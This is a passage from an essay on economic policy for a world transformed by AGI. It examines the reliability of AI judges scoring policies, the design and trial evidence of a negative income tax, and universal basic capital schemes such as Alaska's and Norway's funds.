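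Repeating the evaluation with irrelevant changes is useful because they shouldn't affect the result. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare answers from two chatbots. They could make the weaker chatbot win on 66 of 80 questions just by changing the order of the answers. Models have improved enormously since then, so the figure is a poor guide to judges in 2026, but the test is still useful. For policies, DeepMind's researchers could also vary the wording. "A negative income tax" and "cash for people who earn very little" can describe the same scheme, so a judge that scored them two points apart would be responding to the wording.

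Even a perfectly consistent judge may be wrong about what a policy would do. Some evidence on prediction is encouraging. Luke Hewitt and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and they were just as good for unpublished experiments, which it could not have memorised. Newer models should do better. However, a survey experiment typically measures how people answer questions just after reading something, whereas a negative income tax would work over years. Employers might respond by changing wages, which would change how many people claimed it.

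Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

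A standard formula shows how much this matters for a panel. If n judges are equally reliable and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ (rho), their average is as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent judges (10 divided by 5.5). A hundred would count as only about 2, and adding more would never raise the count above 2. Ten copies of one model could be worse, because they share the same training and differ mainly in the randomness of each run. Averaging their scores removes the randomness, so the results will look stable, but it doesn't remove the shared bias.

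Human experts are the obvious check on AI judges. The check is most informative for policies such as training schemes, where economists have decades of results from real programmes. Near the post-labour asymptote, the experts have no such results to draw on either, and the models learned much of their economics from the experts' writing, so agreement between the two groups may reflect their shared sources. A better test would be to have the AI judges predict the results of new policy trials before they are published. Constantin reports that Legg and his fellow directors acknowledge in the institute's launch essay that AI systems still fail at some basic tasks, although they expect the gaps to close soon. Those failures are a reason to run such a test before relying on the scores.

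Policymakers can also play the situation out themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) describes 26 tabletop games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, in which people from government, business and civil society responded to an imagined crisis caused by AGI. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could cope. The organisers had told them to imagine severe disruption, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The games are more informative about how to respond to a crisis. A player who has run a benefits office may know that its computers can't send a new payment for eighteen months, which a language model may never have read about. But 26 games took over a year, so nobody is likely to test twenty-four policies this way at every level of disruption.

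### The essay's four criteria

Jacobs and Imas judge the eleven policies in their essay by four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility and implementation. In the ordinary sense of these terms, the first covers how much control people have over their own lives and over how they are governed. Welfare and resilience cover how well off a policy leaves people and how well they can withstand a shock. A durable policy works whether AI disrupts a few jobs or nearly all of them. Feasibility depends on cost, political support and whether an office can run the scheme.

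A policy can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. For example, a universal basic income of £10,000 a year in a country with 50 million adults does well on welfare, since it reaches people who have no job and people who would never apply for benefits. It is also durable, because nobody needs a work record to qualify. But it costs £500 billion a year before any savings on other benefits, so its feasibility is poor.

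The effect of a basic income on agency is hard to assess. Someone who receives £10,000 a year has much more control over her life because she can turn down a degrading job or leave a violent partner. But Trammell and Ho point out that a basic income leaves citizens dependent on the state in a way that owning capital would not. If most people had no other income, a government could threaten to cut the payments of a group it disliked, and the group could not go on strike because nobody would need its work. A single score for agency would have to combine the gain in personal freedom with the risk of government coercion, and reasonable judges could easily disagree about the total.

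People could agree on every score and still rank the policies differently. These made-up scores out of 10 compare the basic income with a service that helps people find jobs.

| Policy | Agency | Welfare | Durability | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 6 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Help with finding a job | 5 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

With equal weights, the basic income scores 6.5 and the job service 5.25. If feasibility counts for half of the total and the other three criteria share the rest equally, the job service scores 6.5 and the basic income 5. The job service ranks first when the weight on feasibility is above 4/11, or about 36%. Someone deciding what to do before the next election might well give feasibility more weight than that, while someone planning for the 2040s might give it far less.

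How the scores are combined matters as much as the weights. A weighted average lets high scores on other criteria make up for a policy being nearly impossible to enact, but a basic income that never gets through parliament pays nobody. Suppose the feasibility scores stand for a 20% chance that the basic income is enacted and a 90% chance for the job service, and we multiply each policy's average on the other three criteria by that chance. The basic income gets 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the job service gets 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The job service now ranks well ahead, although none of the original scores has changed.

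A cautious evaluator might instead rank the policies by their lowest scores. The two would then tie at 2, because the job service would be nearly useless in a severe disruption and the basic income would be very hard to introduce. This method is close to the "least regret" approach in DeepMind's paper, though decision theory defines regret more precisely.

Overlapping criteria can also give a benefit extra weight that no one chose. Secure savings make a person more resilient and give her more control over her life, so an evaluation might count them under both welfare and agency. Durability depends on which scenarios the evaluators include. If three out of five involve mass unemployment, policies that don't require a job will look very durable, but an evaluator who included only one such scenario would see less need for them.

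Feasibility is the least stable of the four criteria. Direct payments to most American adults would have looked politically far-fetched in January 2020, but Congress approved them that March. A sudden rise in unemployment from AI might shift opinion just as quickly, so a low feasibility score is a poor reason to stop preparing a policy. A low score may even justify building the payment system early, while there is time to find the faults.

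### Google's stake in the answer

Some policies a government might adopt, such as a tax on AI profits or a limit on how quickly firms could replace workers, would cost Google a lot of money. Google's researchers might therefore favour policies that leave its business alone, perhaps without meaning to. The abstract doesn't name the models used as judges, but if they were copies of Gemini, DeepMind would also have trained the panel.

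A negative income tax is not an obviously self-serving choice for Google, since a government might well tax AI companies to pay for it. But Google has an interest in public acceptance of AI, and a promise of payments may make people more willing to accept losing their jobs. The company would benefit most if general taxation funded the payments and AI development continued at full speed.

The funding and the list of candidates therefore deserve more suspicion than the scores do. A policy left off the list of twenty-four cannot rank first, however honest the judging. It would be useful to know whether the list includes slower deployment of AI or public ownership of a share in AI companies. According to Constantin, Legg, one of DeepMind's leaders, called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow but not pause the release of the most advanced models "worth considering".

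Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest and has published its own proposals. In a survey of possible policy responses, it sorts nine categories of ideas by the scenarios they suit and promises to share ideas openly. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), it describes the main challenge as making sure the gains are widely shared, and commits to trying to prevent or minimise job displacement. The two rival laboratories see the problem in much the same way. That might be because they are right, but they also have the same commercial interests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two parties without such interests. It is more reassuring that Dynan and colleagues are interested in policies that hold up across scenarios, since they work at Harvard University and the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

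The best reply to the objection is that outsiders can check an automated evaluation much more thoroughly than a committee's. Nobody can rerun a meeting of twelve economists with one of them replaced. A sceptic who had the policy descriptions, instructions, model versions, individual scores and weights could repeat DeepMind's evaluation using a competitor's model, or double the weight on democratic empowerment and see whether the negative income tax still ranked first. If it ranked first under most reasonable weights, Google's motives would matter much less. Salesforce released the code for *The AI Economist*, which let other researchers build on it and find its weaknesses.

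The list of policies has to be open too. A sceptic who reruns the same twenty-four policies through a better panel will correct the scores but still leave out the same measures. She would need to add the measures Google would least like to see, describe them as sympathetically as the others, and run the whole evaluation again.

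## The negative income tax

The negative income tax is so called because it works like an income tax in which the amount owed can fall below zero. The abstract of DeepMind's paper contains only a short case for building a strategy on it, which describes the strategy as "resilient and adaptable" without explaining how the tax would help make it so. Alex Imas gave a more specific reason in June 2026, when he told Patel that a negative income tax insures people from the day it becomes law. The way the tax is calculated suggests why it might also be adaptable.

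### How the payments work

A government has to choose two numbers. The guarantee, G, is what a person with no other income receives. The withdrawal rate, t, is how much the payment shrinks for each extra dollar of income. Someone with an income of y receives:

payment = G − t·y

The payment reaches zero at the break-even income, G/t, where G is the guarantee and t is the withdrawal rate. With a guarantee of $16,000 and a withdrawal rate of 40%, payments end at $40,000. That guarantee is close to the US government's 2026 poverty guideline for a person living alone.

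| Income before the scheme | Payment | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $22,000 |
| $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |
| $30,000 | $4,000 | $34,000 |
| $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

Someone who goes from no job to one paying $20,000 loses half of her payment but still ends up $12,000 better off. Somers, Muffels and Künn-Nelen (2021) note in *Micro- and Macro-Economic Effects of Unconditional Basic Income and Participation Income* that most existing welfare and unemployment programmes instead withdraw close to a dollar for every extra dollar earned, so a claimant who takes a few hours' work gains almost nothing.

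The guarantee and the withdrawal rate together determine the break-even income, so combining a generous guarantee with a low rate means paying people well up the income scale. If the government raises the guarantee to $20,000 and keeps the 40% rate, payments continue up to an income of $50,000 and many more people receive them. To keep the break-even income at $40,000, it would have to raise the rate to 50%.

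### Where the idea came from

Milton Friedman made the negative income tax famous in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). At the time, an American could earn $600 before paying income tax, so somebody who earned $400 left $200 of the allowance unused and got no benefit from that $200. Friedman suggested paying people a fraction of their unused allowance. At a rate of 50%, the person who earned $400 would get $100, and somebody with no income would get $300.

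Friedman wasn't the first to propose the idea. The economist George Stigler had suggested negative tax rates in 1946, and the British politician Juliet Rhys-Williams had proposed a related scheme a few years earlier. Friedman wanted his version to replace all American welfare programmes. James Tobin, an economist well to his left, wanted a more generous one that would end poverty. People with very different politics have supported the formula ever since, partly because it leaves open how large the guarantee should be and what it should replace. Those choices matter a great deal to recipients. A disabled man who now gets $20,000 a year in benefits, for example, would lose $4,000 if a $16,000 guarantee replaced them.

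The United States came close to adopting a version of the negative income tax. President Richard Nixon's Family Assistance Plan of 1969 would have guaranteed a family of four $1,600 a year and required many of the adults to accept work. The House of Representatives passed it in 1970, but the Senate never did. In 1975 Congress instead introduced the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages. It resembles a negative income tax for people in work, but someone who earns nothing gets nothing. The credit could help a great deal if AI cut wages and left most people in jobs, but hardly anybody would qualify for it near the post-labour asymptote.

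### How it differs from a basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) can leave each person with the same amount of money as a negative income tax. Suppose the government pays every adult G = $16,000 and taxes all their other income at t = 40%. A person with other income y ends up with G + (1 − t)·y, which equals the y + (G − t·y) she would have under the negative income tax. This also holds above the break-even income of $40,000, as long as the negative income tax comes with an ordinary 40% tax on income over that amount.

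| Earnings | Negative income tax | Basic income | Tax alongside the basic income | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | receives $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $16,000 |
| $20,000 | receives $8,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |
| $100,000 | pays $24,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 | $76,000 |

Comparisons that overlook this can mislead. In *Reinventing the Welfare State*, a brief based on their review of 48 studies, Muffels, Somers and Künn-Nelen (2021) conclude that a negative income tax is better for employment than a UBI. Their main reason is that people below the poverty line face a marginal tax rate of 100% under a UBI, losing a dollar for every dollar they earn. But the researchers define a UBI as going to everyone without a means test, so someone on a UBI with a 40% tax keeps 60 cents of each dollar she earns, just as she would under the matching negative income tax. The finding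 applies to the particular schemes in the studies and is little help in choosing between the two designs.

Everyone ends up with the same income under either policy, but more money passes through the government under a basic income. For the three people in the table, the basic income pays out and collects $48,000, while the negative income tax pays out and collects $24,000. With a basic income, a finance minister therefore has to defend a budget that looks twice as large.

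A UBI and a negative income tax also differ in timing. With a UBI, the government pays everyone each month regardless of income, then recovers the money through taxes from those who turn out not to need it. With a negative income tax, the government must know a person's income before it can pay the right amount, or estimate it and correct any error afterwards.

Some people who qualify for a negative income tax would also fail to get it. The US tax authority estimates that about one in five workers eligible for the earned income tax credit don't claim it. Somers and colleagues mention stigma as another reason people go without benefits they are entitled to, and a payment only for people on low incomes could carry some stigma too. Everybody gets a UBI, so claiming it reveals nothing about the claimant. To pay a UBI, the government still needs an up-to-date list of residents and a way to reach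 people with no bank account or fixed address.

Another design choice is whose income to count. A UBI is usually defined as a payment to individuals, but the American negative income tax experiments of the 1970s assessed families, so a wife's payment depended on her husband's earnings. A woman who wants to leave her husband may care a lot about whether the money comes in her own name.

It is hard to say which design would be politically safer. A UBI gives every voter a visible payment to defend, much as a state pension does. A negative income tax divides the population into people who pay and people who receive, and the payers could vote to cut it. But many voters would object to a UBI that sent $16,000 to a millionaire, even if she paid it all back in tax.

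### Why it responds to a shock

For example, a designer might earn $30,000 and get $4,000 from the scheme. If AI pushes down the price of her work and her pay falls by a third, to $20,000, her payment rises to $8,000, so her income falls by $6,000 instead of $10,000. Parliament doesn't have to vote for the increase, so the scheme is an automatic stabiliser.

The scheme has replaced 40% of her lost pay, the same as the withdrawal rate, because a payment that falls by 40 cents for each extra dollar of income also rises by 40 cents for each dollar lost. Raising the rate to 60% would insure people better against a pay cut but give them less reason to earn more. A basic income with a matching income tax gives the designer the same protection, because her tax bill falls while her payment stays the same. If a sales tax funded the basic income instead, she would bear the whole $10,000 loss.

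Patel pointed out to Imas that the government wouldn't know exactly who had been laid off because of AI, and that paying a former Meta engineer her old $200,000 salary would be politically impossible while millions of people worked for much less. A negative income tax avoids both problems because payments depend only on current income. But that also means the engineer gets the same $16,000 as anyone else with no income, which won't cover her mortgage. The policy prevents destitution but does little to protect a middle-class standard of living.

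As work disappears, the scheme gradually turns into a basic income. For example, if everyone in a country earns $40,000, nobody receives a payment. If everyone's earnings fall to $20,000, they each get $8,000. If earnings fall to nothing, they each get $16,000, which is effectively a UBI. The same law covers both ends of DeepMind's range and everything in between, which may be what the abstract means by "adaptable". Funding the payments once there are no wages to tax is a separate and large problem.

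The guarantee would need to be updated over time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a fixed basic income would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and a fixed guarantee has the same weakness. If average income rises from $40,000 to $80,000, a $16,000 guarantee falls from 40% of the average to 20%. *Redistributive Policies* suggests linking the payment to output, disposable income or the total stock of capital.

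The definition of income would also matter more. If the formula counts only wages, an heir who lives on $200,000 of dividends gets the full guarantee. That is a minor flaw today, but if nearly all income came from capital, the scheme would pay rich and poor people about the same amount unless it counted dividends.

Some advocates, including the blog Continuations, argue that a basic income or negative income tax is essential to sustain demand and so prevent a depression. Imas doubts that automation would shrink the economy in this way. For that to happen, the owners of capital would have to want to buy nothing more, and also stop investing just when AI made investment unusually rewarding. If he is right, the main reason to support people's incomes is their own welfare, though payments could still soften an ordinary recession, as other automatic stabilisers do.

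### What happened to work in the trials

The most common objection to a negative income tax is that people would work less. It gives them two reasons to do so. The payment makes time off more affordable, which economists call the income effect. The withdrawal rate reduces the gain from each hour of work, which they call the substitution effect. At a 40% rate, an hour of work paid at $15 raises a person's income by only $9.

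Between 1968 and 1982 the US government tested both effects in four large experiments. The first enrolled about 1,360 families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The others took place in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver, where about 4,800 families took part. Researchers randomly assigned families to a control group or to one of several schemes with different guarantees and withdrawal rates. In the first experiment the guarantees ranged from 50% to 125% of the poverty line, and the withdrawal rates from 30% to 70%.

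People worked less, but few stopped working. The economist Philip Robins compared the four experiments in 1985. On average, husbands cut their work by about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. Muffels and colleagues report that work fell by 5% to 17%, though most of these declines were not statistically significant.

Even those figures may be too high. Families in the scheme received more money if they reported earning less, which gave them a reason to hide earnings that the control group didn't have. Some of the apparent fall in work was therefore underreporting. Some families also received job training, which made it harder to isolate the effect of the payments. Muffels and colleagues report that researchers who corrected for these and other problems found much smaller effects, some insignificant and some positive.

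In the mid-1970s, the Canadian province of Manitoba ran an experiment called Mincome. In Winnipeg the organisers chose scattered households, as in the United States. In Dauphin, a farming town of roughly 10,000 people, every family could join, and those with no other income received about 60% of Canada's low-income threshold. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned.

The economists Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson estimated that Mincome reduced working hours by only about 1% for men, 3% for wives and 5% for unmarried women. The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner, who studied Dauphin, found that the share of people in the labour market fell by about 11 percentage points. They attributed nearly a third of that fall to the community setting, perhaps because it is easier to leave a bad job or stay at school when your neighbours can do the same. If so, trials that scatter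 a few hundred recipients across a large city understate how much a national scheme would reduce work.

The best recent American evidence comes from a trial that began with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* traces the trial to his belief that some form of basic income may be necessary as AI replaces workers. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month, as they report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. The recipients lived in Illinois and Texas, and their average household income was $29,000. According to Pathways to Work, a US government evidence review, 58% of participants had a job, 57% were parents and 32% had a disability.

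Not counting the payments, recipients' income fell by about $2,000 a year compared with the control group. The payments gave them $11,400 a year more than the control group received, so they lost about 18 cents of other income for each extra dollar and were still $9,400 ahead. Recipients and their partners each worked an hour or two less per week. Over a year, that is one to three full-time weeks, about the same as for the adults in the 1970s. Some supporters of cash payments had hoped that people would use the time to retrain or start businesses. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on degrees, although younger recipients may have studied more, and concluded that other productive activities did not make up for the lost work.

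European results are more favourable. In Finland, unemployed people who received a partial basic income worked as much as the control group in the first year, or very slightly more. In Barcelona, employment fell under most of the ten versions tested, according to Muffels and colleagues. The exceptions were a version that let people keep more of what they earned and one that gave them active help finding work. Of eight Dutch cities, only Utrecht and Apeldoorn had significant gains. These were mostly in part-time work, and occurred among people who got intensive support or kept more of their earnings.

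In a German trial from 2021 to 2024, a charity gave €1,200 a month to about 120 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had middling incomes. In 2025, researchers at the economics institute DIW Berlin reported that the recipients had kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group. Young single people may be the group least likely to cut their hours, though, since the largest reductions in other trials were often among mothers of young children.

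Corinth and Mayhew (2026) review the employment effects of American cash pilots, using a list from the Stanford Basic Income Lab that includes "any program that disburses regular, unconditional cash payments". A flat monthly payment meets that definition, and the payments in the OpenResearch trial (the project Altman started) were also flat. Pilots with flat payments measure the income effect but not the effect of a withdrawal rate, so the experiments of the 1970s are still the closest match for a negative income tax.

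Working less can also have benefits. A parent who spends an extra afternoon a week with a toddler gains something that output doesn't measure. Employers may also have to pay more to keep staff. The economist Jesse Rothstein estimated in 2010 that a dollar spent on a negative income tax would raise recipients' and other workers' after-tax incomes by $1.39 in total, because wages would rise as people worked less. A dollar spent on the earned income tax credit would raise them by only $0.73, because the credit draws more people into work and pushes wages down. But his estimate predates AI that can do the same jobs, and employers who can automate the work cheaply might do that instead of raising pay. *Continuations* presents this as an advantage of an income floor, on the grounds that very cheap labour would slow automation, though people who still want those jobs may disagree.

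### Poverty and health

The effect on poverty depends mostly on the size of the guarantee. If it equals the poverty line and arrives on time, no one who claims it falls below that line. Governments usually consider a smaller guarantee. Muffels and colleagues describe a study that compared guarantees at 50% and 100% of the poverty line. The full guarantee reduced poverty and inequality more but also reduced work more, and the researchers judged the 50% guarantee to be the better balance.

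Many forecasts of this kind apply new tax rules to existing incomes, as if nobody would change their behaviour. A family that gets $8,000 and then earns $3,000 less is only $5,000 better off. When researchers allowed for changes in work, the reduction in poverty became fairly small in a few studies but grew in others because more people on low incomes took jobs.

The evidence on health is more mixed than supporters tend to suggest. The economist Evelyn Forget studied the records from Dauphin decades later and found that hospital admissions had fallen by 8.5% compared with a similar group elsewhere in Manitoba, notably for injuries and mental health. An experiment in 20 Indian villages found less illness where people received payments. A review of 27 studies, which Muffels and colleagues cite, found strong benefits for birth weight and mental health but none for some other outcomes.

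The OpenResearch trial was disappointing by comparison. Stress fell and access to food improved at first, but the gains did not last. Recipients' overall well-being was higher than the control group's in the first year, then returned to the same level. A companion study, which included blood tests, found no improvement in physical health, although recipients used more medical care.

The difference may come partly from what the payments replaced. In the Finnish and Dutch trials, recipients were exempt from some checks on whether they were looking for work, and Muffels and colleagues associate looser rules with less stress and more trust. The American recipients got money but no such exemption. A negative income tax that replaced a strict benefit system might therefore improve mental health more than the same sum paid on top of a low wage. That would be a reason to abolish the checks even if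 the payment stayed small.

### Overlapping withdrawals and late information

A 40% withdrawal rate is moderate by itself, but people on low incomes often face other taxes and benefit reductions at the same time. Suppose a cleaner in the scheme also pays 8% in payroll tax and loses 30 cents of rent support for each extra dollar she earns. She keeps 22 cents of that dollar, so an extra hour at $15 leaves her with $3.30, which may not cover her bus fare.

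The government can fold the rent support into the guarantee, so that only one payment shrinks as she earns more. It can also lower the withdrawal rate. At 25%, however, people would receive part of a $16,000 guarantee until their income reached $64,000. Millions of people who previously received nothing would then qualify, and the taxes that fund the scheme would have to rise. The disincentive would weaken for the poorest workers but spread to many others. Results from Barcelona and Utrecht suggest that letting poor people keep more of their earnings can help them into part-time jobs, but those programmes did not require a national tax rise.

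A more practical problem is that the government may learn about changes in income too late. If it relies on annual tax returns, someone who loses her job in February may wait more than a year for the correct payment. The American experiments avoided this delay by having families report their income every month. That is manageable for a few thousand families when researchers can follow up on missing forms, but it would be harder for a whole country.

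For people in work, Britain's Universal Credit is quite close to a negative income tax, with a withdrawal rate of 55% on take-home pay. Since 2013, British employers have reported wages to the tax office each payday, and Universal Credit uses those reports to set a payment every month. Earlier tax credits, introduced in 2003, were based on annual income and corrected later. In their first year, the government overpaid about a third of the families who received them, then asked for money back from people who had already spent it.

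Using monthly data also created a problem. A shop assistant who is paid every four weeks gets two pay packets in one month of the year, and the system may treat this as a large pay rise. Self-employed people have to report their own earnings, which could matter more if AI pushes people from salaried jobs into freelance work.

A government could avoid much of this by paying everyone the full guarantee each month and recovering it through tax, which is a basic income. The choice between the two designs could therefore depend on how good a country's payroll data are. Britain could probably run a monthly negative income tax fairly soon, while a country where many people work for cash might do better to pay everyone.

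### A payment without a stake

Recipients of a negative income tax depend on the state as much as they would under a basic income, because they don't own the assets that produce the money. Imas, who raised the insurance argument for a negative income tax, worries that a later government could abolish the payments, and thinks giving people shares would be safer. But shares would do little for someone who loses her job six months from now, so he expects countries to combine several policies.

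According to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough on their own, and that he preferred giving people a share in the wealth AI produces.

Trammell and Ho think the worry about dependence may be too fatalistic. Almost every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. Taxpayers keep paying partly because their taxes fund a legal system that punishes anyone who doesn't. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that the solutions to inequality and insecurity already exist. At any given moment, most Americans have no job, including children, pensioners and full-time carers, and the welfare state supports many of them, however imperfectly.

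The precedent is real, but it comes from countries where workers are numerous and can strike. Most of those workers also expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to protect pensions. Owners of AI companies would not expect to need the guaranteed payment, so they would not have that reason to protect it. The guarantee looks secure for the first decade or two, while most voters still work or remember working, but much less certain after that.

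### Trials in an economy that still has jobs

Everyone in these trials lived in an economy with jobs and knew that the payments would end. A permanent scheme could change behaviour more, because people who expect money for life can afford to leave a career that they would have to keep up if the payments lasted only three years. It could also change behaviour less, because the 1970s experiments temporarily cut the reward for working, so participants lost less pay than usual by taking time off during those years. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

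Mass displacement would make the objection about work much weaker. If 100 people are competing for 70 jobs and a guaranteed income persuades five of them to stop looking, employers still fill all 70 jobs, and the other applicants have better odds. The lost work that Vivalt and colleagues measured is a real loss when the economy needs the workers, but it would matter less as employers needed fewer of them. In a mild disruption, where most people move to new jobs, the objection is as strong as ever, so a government might reasonably start with a low guarantee and raise it as vacancies disappear.

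The estimates for poverty and health are less applicable after AGI. In the Illinois and Texas trial, participants received $12,000 a year on top of an average household income of $29,000. After AGI, the payment might replace a salary. A trial in which people became richer can't show how an accountant would cope if her income fell from $70,000 to $16,000. She would also have no job, whereas most participants who cut back on work did so by a few hours a week. Some of the harm of unemployment comes from losing routine, colleagues and status, which a payment doesn't restore.

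Very little research has addressed the problem directly. Of the 48 studies in the review by Somers and colleagues, only one accounted for technological change, and it was a theoretical simulation. In it, having workers invest 10% of their wages in robots led to more growth and less inequality than a basic income funded by a tax on capital. That result depends on people having wages to invest, so they would have to start well before their jobs disappeared.

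A more informative trial would take place where work has already become scarce, such as a town whose main employer has just closed. Researchers could pay every adult there a guaranteed income for ten years, reducing it as their earnings rose, and compare the town with similar ones that got ordinary benefits. They would learn how people live on the money when there are few jobs to return to, and whether the payroll data arrive in time. Young people could still move away to find work, so the trial would only partly reproduce conditions in which work is scarce everywhere.

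## Giving people capital instead of income

A government could give everyone income-producing assets, such as company shares, instead of a guaranteed income. This policy is called universal basic capital (UBC). Alternatively, the government could keep the assets in a sovereign wealth fund and spend the returns on services or on dividends to citizens.

The idea of a capital grant is much older than AI. In the 1790s, the political writer Thomas Paine proposed giving everyone £15 at 21, paid for by a tax on inheritances. The British academic Julian Le Grand lists several later proposals, including his own for £10,000 at 18 and one by Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott for $80,000 at 21. A sum of that size could pay for a degree or start a business for a young person who would go on to earn a wage, but after AGI the capital might have to support her for life.

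Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, call the policy "pre-distribution" because it spreads ownership before income arrives instead of taxing income afterwards. They note that the richest 10% of Americans owned 93% of all US equity in 2024, so income that moves from wages to shares goes mostly to them. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, include an extreme version of this shift among their four scenarios. In that scenario, unemployment rises by two percentage points, the share of people in the labour force falls by four, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the population. Wider ownership would directly address the cause of that inequality.

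Berggruen and Gardels also claim that UBC, unlike a basic income, changes how wealth inequality grows, but this is only partly right. The first shares have to come from somebody, so the initial transfer is ordinary redistribution. And a person who lives on her returns has nothing left to reinvest. If her stake and a billionaire's both earn 4% a year after inflation, and he reinvests half of his return, his wealth doubles in about 35 years while hers stays the same.

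### Who controls the assets

Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control over capital they give people. A basic income ranks low because recipients influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund adds the powers of a shareholder, but the state exercises them. The fund also receives dividends no matter where a company operates, which is useful if AI companies can escape a tax by moving abroad. Under universal basic capital (UBC), people can vote at company meetings and collect dividends directly.

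The details of a scheme can change this ranking. Some shares carry no votes, and if people own units in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, the fund's manager usually casts the votes. Someone who owns a millionth of a company also has little reason to study its accounts. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than UBC would.

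Existing schemes combine these features in different ways. The table includes Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts that the US Congress created for children in 2025.

| Scheme | Who owns the assets | Who votes the shares | Can people sell? | How people benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC with directly held shares | Each citizen | Each citizen | Depends on the rules | Dividends, and money from any sales |
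| Trump Accounts | Each child | Fund managers | Not before 18 | Savings in adulthood |
| Alaska's Permanent Fund | The state | The fund and its managers | No | A yearly payment, and public services |
| Norway's oil fund | The state | The central bank's investment arm | No | Public services |

People could buy shares with a basic income, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should make that choice for them. One reason is that many people might save too little or invest badly. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, though low pay may explain that better than poor judgement. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than an individual, and can invest in private companies that wouldn't accept $500 from one person.

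The paper's other reason for restricting sales of shares is the most important one for a world after AGI. If a few people owned most of the robots, they might be able to dominate everyone else, so each person who keeps her shares helps protect others too. A woman deciding whether to sell will think about her rent, but not about the small loss of protection to her neighbours. This reason applies even to people who manage their money well.

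### Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway both invest oil money through a state fund, but they distribute the returns differently. Each year since 1982, Alaska has paid an equal dividend to its residents, including children. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than 1% of each resident's share of the fund, which held a little over $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 per resident. Most of what the state withdraws from the fund now pays for public services.

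Norway's government spends part of its fund through the ordinary budget instead of paying a dividend. Trammell and Ho describe this as closer to "universal basic services" than to a cash scheme. Berggruen and Gardels put the fund at $1.8 trillion in 2025, or about $320,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The government's guideline is to spend about 3% of it a year, or about $9,600 per person.

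A Norwegian therefore gets far more from her country's fund than an Alaskan gets from the state's, but she can't choose to spend it on rent, and if she loses her job, it helps her only through the benefits and services parliament has decided to provide. The Alaskan gets cash, but the amount is unpredictable and too small to live on. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the dividend to $1,022 because low oil prices had caused a budget shortfall. The following year, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the dividend annually, like other spending. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but the yearly payment is about as easy to cut as any other benefit.

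### The argument from power

Trammell and Ho give a historical reason to worry about such cuts. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because factory owners needed literate workers who lived close together. Those workers could organise, and they could strike if the elite ignored them. Once robots do all the work, people who live on a government payment can no longer threaten to strike.

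"Economic Policy for AGI" argues that taxpayers in rich countries already keep one another paying for people who do not work, but acknowledges that the same reasoning could justify having no policy. Without a policy, robot owners might all give money away each year because the others would refuse to deal with anyone who stopped. That arrangement could last indefinitely, but one crisis or private renegotiation could also end it, and nobody proposes relying on it. A basic income backed by law is sturdier, but if recipients lose their bargaining power, it too depends on wealthy people continuing to cooperate.

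Owning shares does not remove this dependence, because a share is an entry in a register that has value because courts and police enforce it. A government that could abolish a basic income could also tax dividends at 90%. Still, many constitutions require compensation when the state takes property, while few guarantee future benefits. If ordinary people hold the same kind of shares as the rich, a government also has to take one group's shares without alarming the other.

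Britain's Child Trust Fund gave babies a voucher, usually worth £250 or £500, to invest until they turned 18. The government stopped giving vouchers to new babies in 2011, but children who already had accounts kept their money. Governments can easily stop giving out capital but find it hard to take back what they have already given, so people are safest if they receive it while they still have enough political power to demand it.

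Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version, "UBC + kill switches", in which each citizen would own actual equipment fitted with a device that let her redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. Turning off her machines would replace going on strike. They acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly. A criminal or foreign government that got hold of enough switches could cut off a city's power. But the idea shows how little control ordinary shares give their owners, since someone with 50 shares in a robotics company can't turn off a single robot.

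### How large a stake people would need

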